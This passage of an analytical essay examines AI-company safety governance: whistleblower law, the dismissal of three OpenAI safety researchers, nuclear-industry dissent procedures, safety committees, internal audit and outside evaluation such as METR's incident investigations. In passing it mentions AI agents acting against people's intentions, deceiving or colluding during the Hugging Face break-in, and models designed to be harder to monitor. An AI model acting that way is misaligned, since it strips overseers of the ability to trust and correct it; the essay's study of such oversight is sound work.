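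This argument against a duty to report incidents is reasonable, but it doesn't justify a threshold nearly as high as death or injury. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could send a brief notice first and a full report later, and combine less urgent events in periodic reports. The argument is weaker against protecting employees. Every required incident report takes work, but a ban on retaliation puts little burden on a company unless it wants to punish someone or has to defend itself against a claim that it did.

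Trade secrets are a more serious concern because a good description of a hazard may reveal how a company trains its models. SB 53 addresses this by limiting who can receive a report. Employees' reports to the state are exempt from public records requests, and officials must strongly consider the risk to trade secrets before sharing the reports. The federal bill is looser. It would protect disclosures to any member of Congress, and congressional offices vary in their ability to handle secret technical material. A short list of secure recipients would reduce that risk without excluding any employees.

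Wider coverage would probably also bring more mistaken reports, because someone who sees one part of a system is more likely to misjudge the whole. Suppose only one in 20 reports reveals a serious hazard and each takes two person-days to check. Checking would then take 40 person-days for each hazard found, a small effort compared with the weeks that OpenAI's largest planned training run was on hold after the break-in. To be protected, employees would still need a reasonable belief that the danger was real, and courts have applied the "substantial and specific danger" test to government workers for decades.

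Some employees who expect to be dismissed for poor work may report a concern in the hope that it will protect them. SB 53 already puts a heavy burden of proof on the company once the employee has shown a link between the report and the punishment. Gitau and colleagues would add a presumption that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation. This presumption is harder to justify than their other proposals, because it would help an employee who timed a report well as much as one who had found a real danger. A company that keeps honest performance records could still rebut it.

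Broad coverage also does little for someone who can't wait for a remedy. Under the federal bill, an employee who lost their job would first complain to the Labor Department, and could go to court only if the department had not made a final decision within 180 days. They might have no salary for those six months, and an employee on a work visa might have to leave the country before anyone ruled on the case.

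## What has happened to AI employees who spoke up?

An employee who claims retaliation may wait months for a decision after being dismissed. Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The researchers and the company disagree about the reason, and neither side has published the documents that would settle it.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

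Korbak worked on keeping models' chains of thought useful for catching misbehaviour and was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni worked on tests for misalignment and took part in that investigation. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

OpenAI said the three researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). On October 9 OpenAI added that its policies were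 clear and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Two of the researchers have described the reasons OpenAI gave for firing them. Korbak said it was because of how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni said OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. Koch and his two co-authors support AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral. They point out that the firings came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that commits companies to working with an independent auditor or evaluator. The timing is awkward for OpenAI, but it is weak evidence of why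 the company fired them.

The researchers gave their side in a letter to three bodies that oversee or advise on safety at the company. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, tell three rather different stories:

- Korbak says the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still writing its internal policies while the work went on. He tried to follow the policies as they then stood.
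- Balesni was working on commitments between companies to keep models' reasoning readable. He says he coordinated with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

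All three deny leaking to the news site The Information, which had reported on new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They also mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo. They write that they never had a chance to answer this because nobody at OpenAI had raised it with them.

The letter does not claim that OpenAI fired them for raising safety concerns, an accusation Balesni made separately on X. Its narrower argument, about the effect on the people who remain, is easier to defend.

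### Guessing where the line is

The three argue that if OpenAI now fires people for conduct that was normal a month earlier, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". Clear rules would let employees avoid what is forbidden and still discuss everything else. But if employees know only that a colleague lost his job after talking to METR, they will probably talk to METR less, even about things the company would be happy to share, and the most cautious are likely to withdraw first.

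The researchers regard contact with outside experts as itself a safety mechanism. If they are right, OpenAI could lose this safeguard without anyone deciding to remove it, because each employee would sensibly choose on their own to keep quiet.

This argument holds even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three. An employer has good reasons to keep the details of a dismissal private, such as protecting the people involved and the risk of a lawsuit, but it can still restate the rule. The letter asks OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which the company could do without mentioning the three. The letter also asks OpenAI to keep its September commitment to give outside evaluators access like that of employees, and not to go ahead with changes that make models harder to monitor.

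The argument fits Wang's case least well, because her account describes a technical failure and an accident, not an unclear rule. If that account is complete, OpenAI punished someone for a slip she had reported herself. Colleagues would learn to hide their own slips, which just culture is meant to prevent.

There are also gaps in what the other two say. Balesni says he acted "with the understanding" that senior people supported his work, which is weaker than permission to share a particular document. Korbak says he made every effort to follow the policies, but he could still have broken one. A working norm can also be a bad one, as NASA's acceptance of damaged O-rings was. If OpenAI's staff had become too free with secrets, the company had reason to tighten its rules, though it would have been fairer to announce the change before enforcing it.

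Under Reason's chart, much would depend on whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were, and the researchers say the company was still developing them. Both could be true, because a company can have a clear general rule on confidential information but no procedure for an investigation whose purpose is to show it to outsiders.

Outsiders can't resolve this without seeing the rules in force at the time, the material the researchers shared, and any approvals they had. Joshua Achiam, who was OpenAI's chief futurist until July, wrote that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but that the type of information at issue was crucial to judging the firings. Even those records might not reveal the motive, because a company can dismiss a critic for a genuine breach that it would have overlooked in someone else. To test for that, an investigator would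 need to know how OpenAI treated similar breaches by people who had raised no concerns.

### Earlier disputes at OpenAI

In April 2024, OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had sent a safety document to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive, and that this was normal at the company. He had earlier written to the board about weak security. These details come from Aschenbrenner himself, as thezvi also cautioned in *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI told the New York Times that his concerns did not lead to his dismissal.

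His account closely resembles Balesni's, two and a half years later. If both men are right, OpenAI had plenty of time to write down what staff may show to outside researchers. If OpenAI is right, safety staff twice misjudged what they were allowed to share, which is also a reason to make the rules clearer.

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who led its product policy team. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that she had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content, partly because she doubted the company could keep it from children. OpenAI's stated reason for the dismissal was that she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false". The company said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

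In all these cases, OpenAI gave a reason unrelated to safety that outsiders could not check. This pattern is consistent with disguised retaliation, but also with OpenAI dismissing each person for a real breach, because a large company dismisses people regularly and reporters are most interested in those who had criticised it.

### How common is retaliation?

Estimates of how often employees suffer retaliation for reporting misconduct vary widely. In a large study of the Australian public service led by A. J. Brown and published in 2008, 22% of employees who had reported wrongdoing said that managers or colleagues had treated them badly. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a US nonprofit, found that 79% of American employees who reported misconduct in 2020 said they had suffered retaliation, up from 44% in 2017. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied major frauds at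 large US companies. In 82% of the cases where a named employee had exposed the fraud, that employee said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

Much of this range probably comes from whom the researchers asked. Suppose 100 people at a company raise concerns. Managers settle 80 of these quietly, and two of those 80 people suffer for it. The other 20 people take their concerns further, and 12 of them suffer and leave. The same events then give three rates of retaliation:

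| Who answers the survey | People asked | Suffered retaliation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who raised a concern | 100 | 14 | 14% |
| Only those who took it further | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Only those still at the company | 88 | 2 | 2% |

A company that surveys only its current staff therefore misses the people it treated worst. An AI developer could reduce this problem by including former employees. A charity that hears mainly from people in serious disputes, on the other hand, gets a rate that is far too high for ordinary reports.

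Respondents also decide for themselves what counts as retaliation. Someone who gets a poor review after raising a concern may see it as retaliation when their work was poor, or accept it as fair when the manager was retaliating. The rise from 44% to 79% in three years is so steep that it may partly reflect how people understood the question in 2020, a year of layoffs and upheaval at work.

There is less evidence on whether seeing someone punished silences colleagues. Asking people whether they would still speak up is a poor test. Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran (2005) pooled 26 samples with more than 18,000 people and found that personal and workplace factors were more closely related to what people said they would report than to what they actually reported.

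Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that when US states raised unemployment benefits, which made losing a job less costly, workers filed more safety complaints with the federal workplace safety agency. This suggests that fear of dismissal suppresses reports. The study does not measure the effect of watching a colleague lose their job. AI researchers also have little reason to care about unemployment benefits, and may care more about losing shares or a work visa.

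Nuclear regulators act on the effect without waiting for an exact estimate of its size. When a plant punishes someone who raised a concern, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission may send a "chilling effect letter" asking how the plant is making sure others still feel free to speak. OpenAI could usefully answer the same question, whether or not it treated the three researchers fairly.

### Two resignations

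Other critics left by choice. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, and said he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he thought their safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, though he did not call it fake. He argued that researchers see the hazards but carry on because they believe a rival would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

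Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was right about the danger. He said that Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". This was his own view, not an official answer from the company, but it is unusual for a serving manager to concede so much.

David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later. He had led the drafting of its current safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches. In an essay for The Atlantic on October 3, he argued that the company's culture is the problem and that specific rules or new laws will not be enough to fix it. OpenAI releases a system, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, an approach it calls iterative deployment. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*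 (2026), Robinson wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable.

He thinks AI developers should work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). One person's slip should not be able to cause a disaster. If three safeguards each fail once in 100 uses and fail independently, all three fail together once in a million uses. They protect far less if one cause can defeat them all. In the Hugging Face case, flaws in one package service defeated several barriers.

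Robinson had apparently never worked with anyone at OpenAI who had practical experience preventing plane crashes or reactor meltdowns. The Chinese account that reports this, 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, is sensational in tone but retells his essay at length. It also describes a training run after the Hugging Face break-in in which staff took two and a half hours to stop the run after a monitor raised an alarm. OpenAI's August rules called for a pause about an hour after a severe alert. This alert may not have counted as severe, but if it did, the delay is good evidence for Robinson's view that a written rule is not enough.

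OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). It had some recent evidence for this, since in the same week it had shelved the launch of a new model that failed its safety tests (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

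The nuclear comparison works best for containment, because a company can add independent barriers around a test without fully understanding the model inside. It works less well for alignment, because engineers know what makes a reactor melt down, but nobody can yet calculate whether a model will behave well when unobserved. Robinson recognises this and wants new science on that question before anyone builds much stronger systems.

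Robinson's contrast between culture and rules is too sharp, though. Nuclear operators developed their careful habits under licensing and inspection, and a plant that neglects those habits can lose its licence. He himself concluded that the pressure for safety at AI companies has to come from outside.

### Leave or stay?

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, people can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people stay longer, so voice has more time to work.

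Exit (leaving) can weaken voice (complaining), because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad even as they lost customers to trucks, because the customers who would have complained loudest had switched.

Something similar may have happened at OpenAI in 2024. Jan Leike, who led a team working on the control of future AI systems, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team almost immediately, according to Lawfare. Altman agreed that the company had more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that by August, departures had cut the number of people working on the safety of highly capable AI from about 30 to about 16. He thought the people who left had given up one by one, without coordinating. He also described a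 "chilling effect" on those who tried to publish research about the risks. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

On October 8, 2026, a week after the three dismissals, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio published an essay titled "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". There is a good case for his advice. Skilled employees lend a company credibility it may not deserve, and losing them may force it to slow down. People who leave can usually criticise the company more freely, although they still owe it confidentiality.

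Hirschman also gave a reason to distrust the decision to stay. He observed that officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration who privately opposed the Vietnam War seldom resigned. Colleagues came to expect their objections and discounted them, while the dissenters felt they were doing some good. He added that when an organisation can harm the whole public, its members may feel more obliged to stay as it gets worse, because they want to prevent the worst outcomes. A safety researcher could use that reasoning to justify staying at an AI developer indefinitely.

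The main argument for staying is that employees have information and access that outsiders lack. An outsider would not have seen the agents' first notes in May, and a former employee's knowledge of a fast-moving company is soon out of date. Resigning also doesn't protect a researcher from a harmful model, which could affect them wherever they work. People who leave can even start a new competitor. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and Coxon now accuses both companies of taking part in the same race.

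Bengio's advice is therefore stronger for some jobs than for others. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so when he left, Anthropic lost labour that he thought was doing harm. But if an engineer who watches for misbehaving agents leaves, the company may replace them with someone less willing to raise an alarm. People in such jobs have good reason to stay while managers still act on their warnings. They could guard against the trap Hirschman described by deciding beforehand what would make them leave, such as the company restarting a dangerous test over their written objection.

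Employees who leave can also return. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined the board of its foundation in September 2026. He also joined the committee that has final approval over the company's safety decisions, which gives him more authority than he would have as a researcher.

Some online commenters wanted anyone who leaves OpenAI or another AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how much stock they held and how much they had sold. That request is reasonable, since giving up a fortune, as Kokotajlo was prepared to do, is better evidence of sincerity than leaving after cashing out. But the disclosure only helps outsiders judge whether the person believes the warning, which can still be correct even if the person is rich.

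### Speaking together

Hirschman thought voice works better when the people using it can credibly threaten to leave. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought back Altman, whom it had just fired. Altman returned within days. Staff showed that they could overturn a decision by acting together, but they used that power to reinstate a chief executive. The board members who then lost their seats included people Kokotajlo regarded as focused on safety. The dismissed researchers ended their letter with "OpenAI is nothing without its people," the slogan staff had used in the campaign to bring Altman back.

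In July 2026, many AI employees made a safety demand together by signing the "Pacing the Frontier" petition. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 OpenAI employees signed it and that it popularised the term "pacing", which Wang had coined. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a plan for the industry to slow down, and Altman backed it. The petition supplied the plan's vocabulary and showed executives that many of their staff would support it. It is hard to say how much the petition contributed to the plan, because the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation had also put the companies under pressure by then.

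Each signatory is safer when many people sign. If a company dismissed three of 394 signatories at random, each would face a risk of about 0.8%. Organisers face more risk because the company can tell who drafted the text or recruited the others. Nobody has shown that Wang's part in the pacing campaign contributed to her dismissal, but a colleague thinking of starting another petition may wonder whether it did. A trusted outsider could reduce organisers' risk by keeping names secret until, say, 50 people had signed.

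A petition is a good way to show that a worry is common. It is less suited to exposing a hazard that several teams created together, because 400 people can sign a general demand without any of them describing the fault. To expose the hazard, a few people would each have to describe the part they know. In the earlier example of the unmonitored test, one person from each of the three teams could describe that team's choice without having to accuse anybody, though none of them could prove much alone.

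On November 24, 2026, Axios reported on AI company staff's fears about their employers' unreleased models. Outsiders can't test these models, so they have to judge the fears by who holds them and whether accounts from different teams agree. Even if many employees are worried, they could be wrong about what a model will do, and only the company and anyone it lets in or a government sends could check.

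## Who can make a company act on a warning?

After someone confirms a warning, a person with authority still has to act on it. The New York Times reported on September 29, 2026, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the newspaper had seen emails in which executives called for faster model testing, and the testing then went ahead without appropriate security checks. If that account is right, OpenAI needed a better way to act on warnings more than another way to collect them.

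### From receipt to repair

A company that takes a warning seriously has to do six things:

1. Record the warning and tell the sender who is dealing with it.
2. Have it assessed by someone who has no stake in the answer.
3. Stop the activity if it could do harm before the assessment ends.
4. Give the sender a written answer with reasons.
5. Let the sender appeal to someone who did not make the decision.
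6. Check later that somebody made the repair and that it works.

The second and third steps are the hardest for a company to carry out alone. Suppose pausing a test for five days costs $1 million, and continuing has a 2% chance of causing $100 million of damage. The expected damage is $2 million, so the pause is worth it. But if nine-tenths of the damage would fall on other people, the company's own expected loss is only $200,000, so a manager who counts only the company's losses will let the test run.

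### How the US nuclear regulator handles disagreement

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors, has a formal procedure for staff who think the agency itself has made a mistake. An employee or contractor can file a "differing professional opinion" against an established technical, legal or policy position. The directive from the NRC (2023) sets these steps and targets:

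| Step | What happens | Target in business days |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | A programme manager checks that the issue qualifies | 10 |
| Rapid resolution | The manager may try to get the employee and the decision-maker to agree | 10 |
| Panel | The agency appoints a panel, normally of three experts, including one the employee suggested | 10 |
| Report | The panel investigates and makes recommendations | 75 |
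| Decision | A senior official replies in writing with reasons and any follow-up work | 30 |
| Appeal, if an employee wants one | The agency's executive director or the commissioners decide | 77 |

Employees normally have to discuss the matter with managers before they file. On the form, they then state which position they disagree with, what they would do instead, and what might happen if the agency rejects their view.

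Several rules keep the argument on the technical question. Employees should leave people's names out of the submission, and the panel should ignore their motives and qualifications. Allegations of misconduct go to the inspector general instead. Early in its review, the panel must also seek the employee's agreement to a written summary of the issues, which makes it harder for the panel to replace the employee's question with a simpler one.

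Under the procedure, the responsible director also sets completion dates for follow-up work and keeps the employee informed. If the work falls behind, the director has to explain the delay to the head of the enforcement office, who can report serious or repeated delays to the agency's top leadership.

The procedure is less independent than it looks, because the panel only makes recommendations and the director of the office that produced the disputed document normally decides. An appeal moves the decision outside that office, but contractors cannot appeal. Nobody can file anonymously, although a manager can submit an opinion for an employee who wants to stay unnamed.

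It is also slow. The first five targets add up to 135 business days, or 27 weeks. An appeal, which the employee has 15 business days to file, brings the total to about 45 weeks. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a case at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, where one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The licence let the reactor run for up to 10 days with one generator, but the NRC approved the owner's requests to extend this to 21 days and then 62. NRC staff filed differing professional opinions against the approvals. Under today's targets, an employee who objected on the first of those 62 days would get a decision about four months after the 62 days had ended. Senior officials can act sooner on an urgent danger, but filing an opinion does not stop anything by itself.

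The NRC has a separate non-concurrence process that lets reviewers object to a draft document before the agency commits itself. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #194* gives the example of ten inspectors and supervisors reviewing an inspection report on the Oconee plant in South Carolina. An AI developer would probably benefit more from this kind of objection, because objecting to a planned test is most useful before the test starts.

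### How much do NRC staff use and trust it?

NRC staff filed no more than about 25 non-concurrences in any year from 2007 to 2019, according to a chart on an NRC poster. The agency had roughly 3,000 to 4,000 employees in those years, so fewer than one in 100 used the process each year. Differing professional opinions are even rarer. Informal talks may settle most disagreements, as the NRC intends, or staff may think a formal objection will hurt their careers.

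Fear seems to play some part. A panel that reviewed the process for the NRC (2002) recommended adding an appeal and steps to reduce fear of retaliation. In 2018 the agency completed a study of reprisal against staff who raised concerns, and it drew on that study when it revised the directive in 2023. The agency was still addressing the same fear two decades after the panel's review, which suggests that written assurances did not remove it, though this does not show how many employees feel it.

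An AI developer that copied the process would also have to change the NRC's form, which asks the employee to identify an established position and, if possible, the document that contains it. In the earlier example of the unmonitored test, the employee would have no position to cite. Employees should be able to write "nobody has decided this" and ask for a decision.

### Employee concerns programmes and Davis-Besse

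Most companies that run US nuclear plants have an employee concerns programme, an office outside the normal chain of management that investigates safety worries and reports back to the person who raised them. The NRC encourages these programmes but does not require them, and workers can also go straight to the NRC.

A regulator can make such a programme much stronger. In 1996, after complaints that the Millstone plant in Connecticut had punished workers for raising concerns, the NRC ordered the plant's owner to write a plan for handling workers' concerns and to hire an independent overseer approved by the NRC. Millstone's reactors were already shut down and could not restart without the NRC's permission, so the owner had a strong reason to satisfy the overseer. The first reactor did not restart until 1998.

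The company running the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio had an ombudsman for employees' concerns and received many warnings. From about 1990, engineers asked for larger openings in the structure over the reactor vessel so that workers could inspect and clean its lid, but the company, which later became part of FirstEnergy, kept putting off the work. By 1999, rust was clogging the filters of radiation monitors so quickly that staff had to change them every few days. In 2000, workers photographed rust-coloured deposits of boric acid running down from the lid.

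In August 2001 the NRC asked the operators of similar reactors about cracks in the tubes that pass through the reactor lid. It wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect the tubes by the end of the year. FirstEnergy asked to wait until it refuelled the reactor in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but the agency accepted a compromise that let it run until mid-February 2002. In March, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football through the steel of the lid. Only a stainless steel lining about a centimetre thick was holding back the reactor's high-pressure water.

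The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay in large part to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC's chairman disputed this. The reactor stayed shut for two years, and juries later convicted two employees of misleading the NRC about the inspections.

Workers at Davis-Besse had noticed and recorded the symptoms. But the company that assessed those symptoms had a financial interest in running the reactor, and nobody made it finish the repair that engineers had requested. The NRC could have ordered a shutdown but did not, so having an outside body with legal powers is not always enough.

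### Safety committees at AI developers

AI developers have set up bodies to advise on safety or approve decisions about models. The companies' published rules, some of them from 2025, give these bodies very different powers:

| Body | Who appoints it | What it sees | Can it stop work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | Tests for dangerous abilities and plans for safeguards | No. It advises the chief executive or a delegate, who decides |
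| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation | Safety decisions, and any reports it demands from leadership | Yes, it can halt a release |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | The company, from its own staff | Risk assessments, and reports of breaches of the safety framework | Yes, by refusing to approve developing or deploying a model |
| Anthropic's board | Shareholders and a trust whose members own no shares | Quarterly updates on reported breaches | Yes, it can overrule management |
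| Google DeepMind's safety councils | Management | Plans for models that reach a warning threshold | They can withhold approval of a plan, but the rules do not settle which council decides |

OpenAI's committee has the clearest independent power. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could halt a release even if the model met the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, was to sit on the foundation's board and be only an observer on the company's board. Paul Christiano, who has deep technical knowledge, joined the committee in September 2026.

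But a power over releases would not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, which began in an internal test. OpenAI's planned rules on who may pause an activity fit better. Even a committee with power over tests would be too slow if it had to meet before acting. Licensed reactor operators can shut down a reactor on their own authority and explain afterwards. A developer could give its on-call staff the same right to stop a test, and have the committee approve any restart.

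The Safety Advisory Group, by contrast, is close enough to the work to understand a warning, but the leaders who appoint its members can also overrule them. Anthropic's officer has more authority, but staff need another route for complaints about the officer's own approvals, and Anthropic provides one.

### The case for internal audit

In a 2023 paper, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, the governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposed that these companies set up internal audit teams, which other industries have long used. An internal audit team examines whether a company's controls work. It is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board, usually through the audit committee.

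Schuett relied on the "three lines" model of corporate risk management, in which the people who do the work manage its risks, risk specialists support and challenge them, and internal auditors check both groups. He argued that auditors could find ineffective safety practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and be a contact for whistleblowers.

In the case of the models that Anthropic accidentally trained on their own reasoning, an internal auditor would have asked who was responsible for keeping the reasoning away from the reward code, not whether a particular model was dangerous. If nobody had been able to answer, the auditor could have reported the gap without deciding which team was to blame.

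Schuett acknowledged that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can gain too much influence over it, and that it needs people who can recognise a bad practice. Auditors normally cannot stop work themselves. They can tell the board that a repair is late, but this helps only if the directors then press management about it.

### What outside investigators need

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, METR proposed a standard approach to investigating such events. Under the proposal, as described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, developers would log every serious case of an agent acting against people's intentions, and independent researchers would lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst cases. METR had documented 44 incidents in a May report covering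 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Investigators would first establish which models took part, what safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived people or colluded. They would then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned repairs would remove it.

METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the deepest inquiries, it suggested removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggested publishing basic facts from a narrower inquiry first.

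The Hugging Face investigation fell well short of this under the terms OpenAI set. But even METR's questions are more about models than management. Interviews with staff could reveal who received a warning and what they did with it, but only if the terms of the investigation allow those questions.

In September OpenAI committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to what its employees have. This would be a large improvement if it lets evaluators open internal documents, use unreleased models and ask follow-up questions. Much depends on which employees OpenAI means, since someone on one team may know nothing about another team's choices. An evaluator needs to see more than most employees do to find a fault that several teams created. Evaluators also need employees who feel free to answer them, and OpenAI's dismissal of its contact for METR will have made some staff more careful about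 what they say.

### METR's review of Anthropic

Evaluators have had more practice reviewing a company's own account of its risks. METR's *Updates* lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, or sections of them, between October 2025 and November 2026. In the October 2026 review, METR examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

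The review is good evidence that an evaluator invited by a company can still criticise it in public. It also shows why access matters, because examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed. But METR could not make Anthropic change anything. If Anthropic ignored the criticism, METR could repeat it in the next review or decline to do one.

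### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks. In early December, the companies agreed on dates for them, which Stan (2026) listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

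| Layer | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment, and keep models from entering systems in unintended ways | Roadmap by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix problems | December 31, 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hired by December 31, 2026. No date for finishing the work |
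| An independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure staff fix problems | Companies "aim" to hold a meeting by January 31, 2027 |

This is close to the structure Schuett recommended, and it covers the last of the six steps because both the internal team and the board committee must check repairs. But as Mascellino describes the layers, the auditor cannot stop a test, and employees have no right to a written answer or an appeal.

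The December wording also blurs the distinction between monitoring models and checking the controls that monitor them. The White House said the companies would form a team and hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Under the accord, the internal team's job is to check the controls. If a company has one team do both jobs, that team will be checking its own work.

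The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration's AI task force adopted a charter in mid-October. It told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). By early December the companies had a list of tasks and deadlines, but none of the deadlines had arrived.

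### Should a company choose its own checkers?

Critics object that under most of these arrangements, the company picks and pays the people who check it. The best evidence for this worry comes from pollution audits. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher.

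For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much assigning auditors at random mattered alone. Repeating a pollution measurement is also much easier than repeating a judgement about whether an AI model is safe.

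Companies reply that only insiders and invited guests know enough to judge. Trump made a similar point at the signing when he said it was hard to bring someone in to examine such complex models. METR's use of withheld evidence supports the companies' view. Checkers do need access and expertise, but they do not have to be chosen by the company. The NRC's panels consist of insiders, and an employee who files an opinion can suggest one of the members. At Millstone the owner hired the overseer, but the regulator had to approve the choice.

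Who pays inspectors or auditors may matter less than who controls their work. Reactor owners pay fees that cover most of the NRC's budget, but they do not choose their inspectors. METR and Redwood Research took no money for the Hugging Face investigation, yet OpenAI controlled its scope. An auditor paid by OpenAI but free to examine any relevant evidence would probably have learned more about why the warnings failed.

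Outside access also has drawbacks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. An evaluator that holds several developers' secrets would be an attractive target. Few groups have the skill to do this work, so assigning them at random, as in Gujarat, might mean choosing between two or three.

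A government could choose the evaluators, but it may have a stake of its own. Trump said in September that he was considering a 10-person board to oversee AI safety. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The donation is a good reason to publish how the board picks evaluators and what they find, though it does not prove the board would favour OpenAI.

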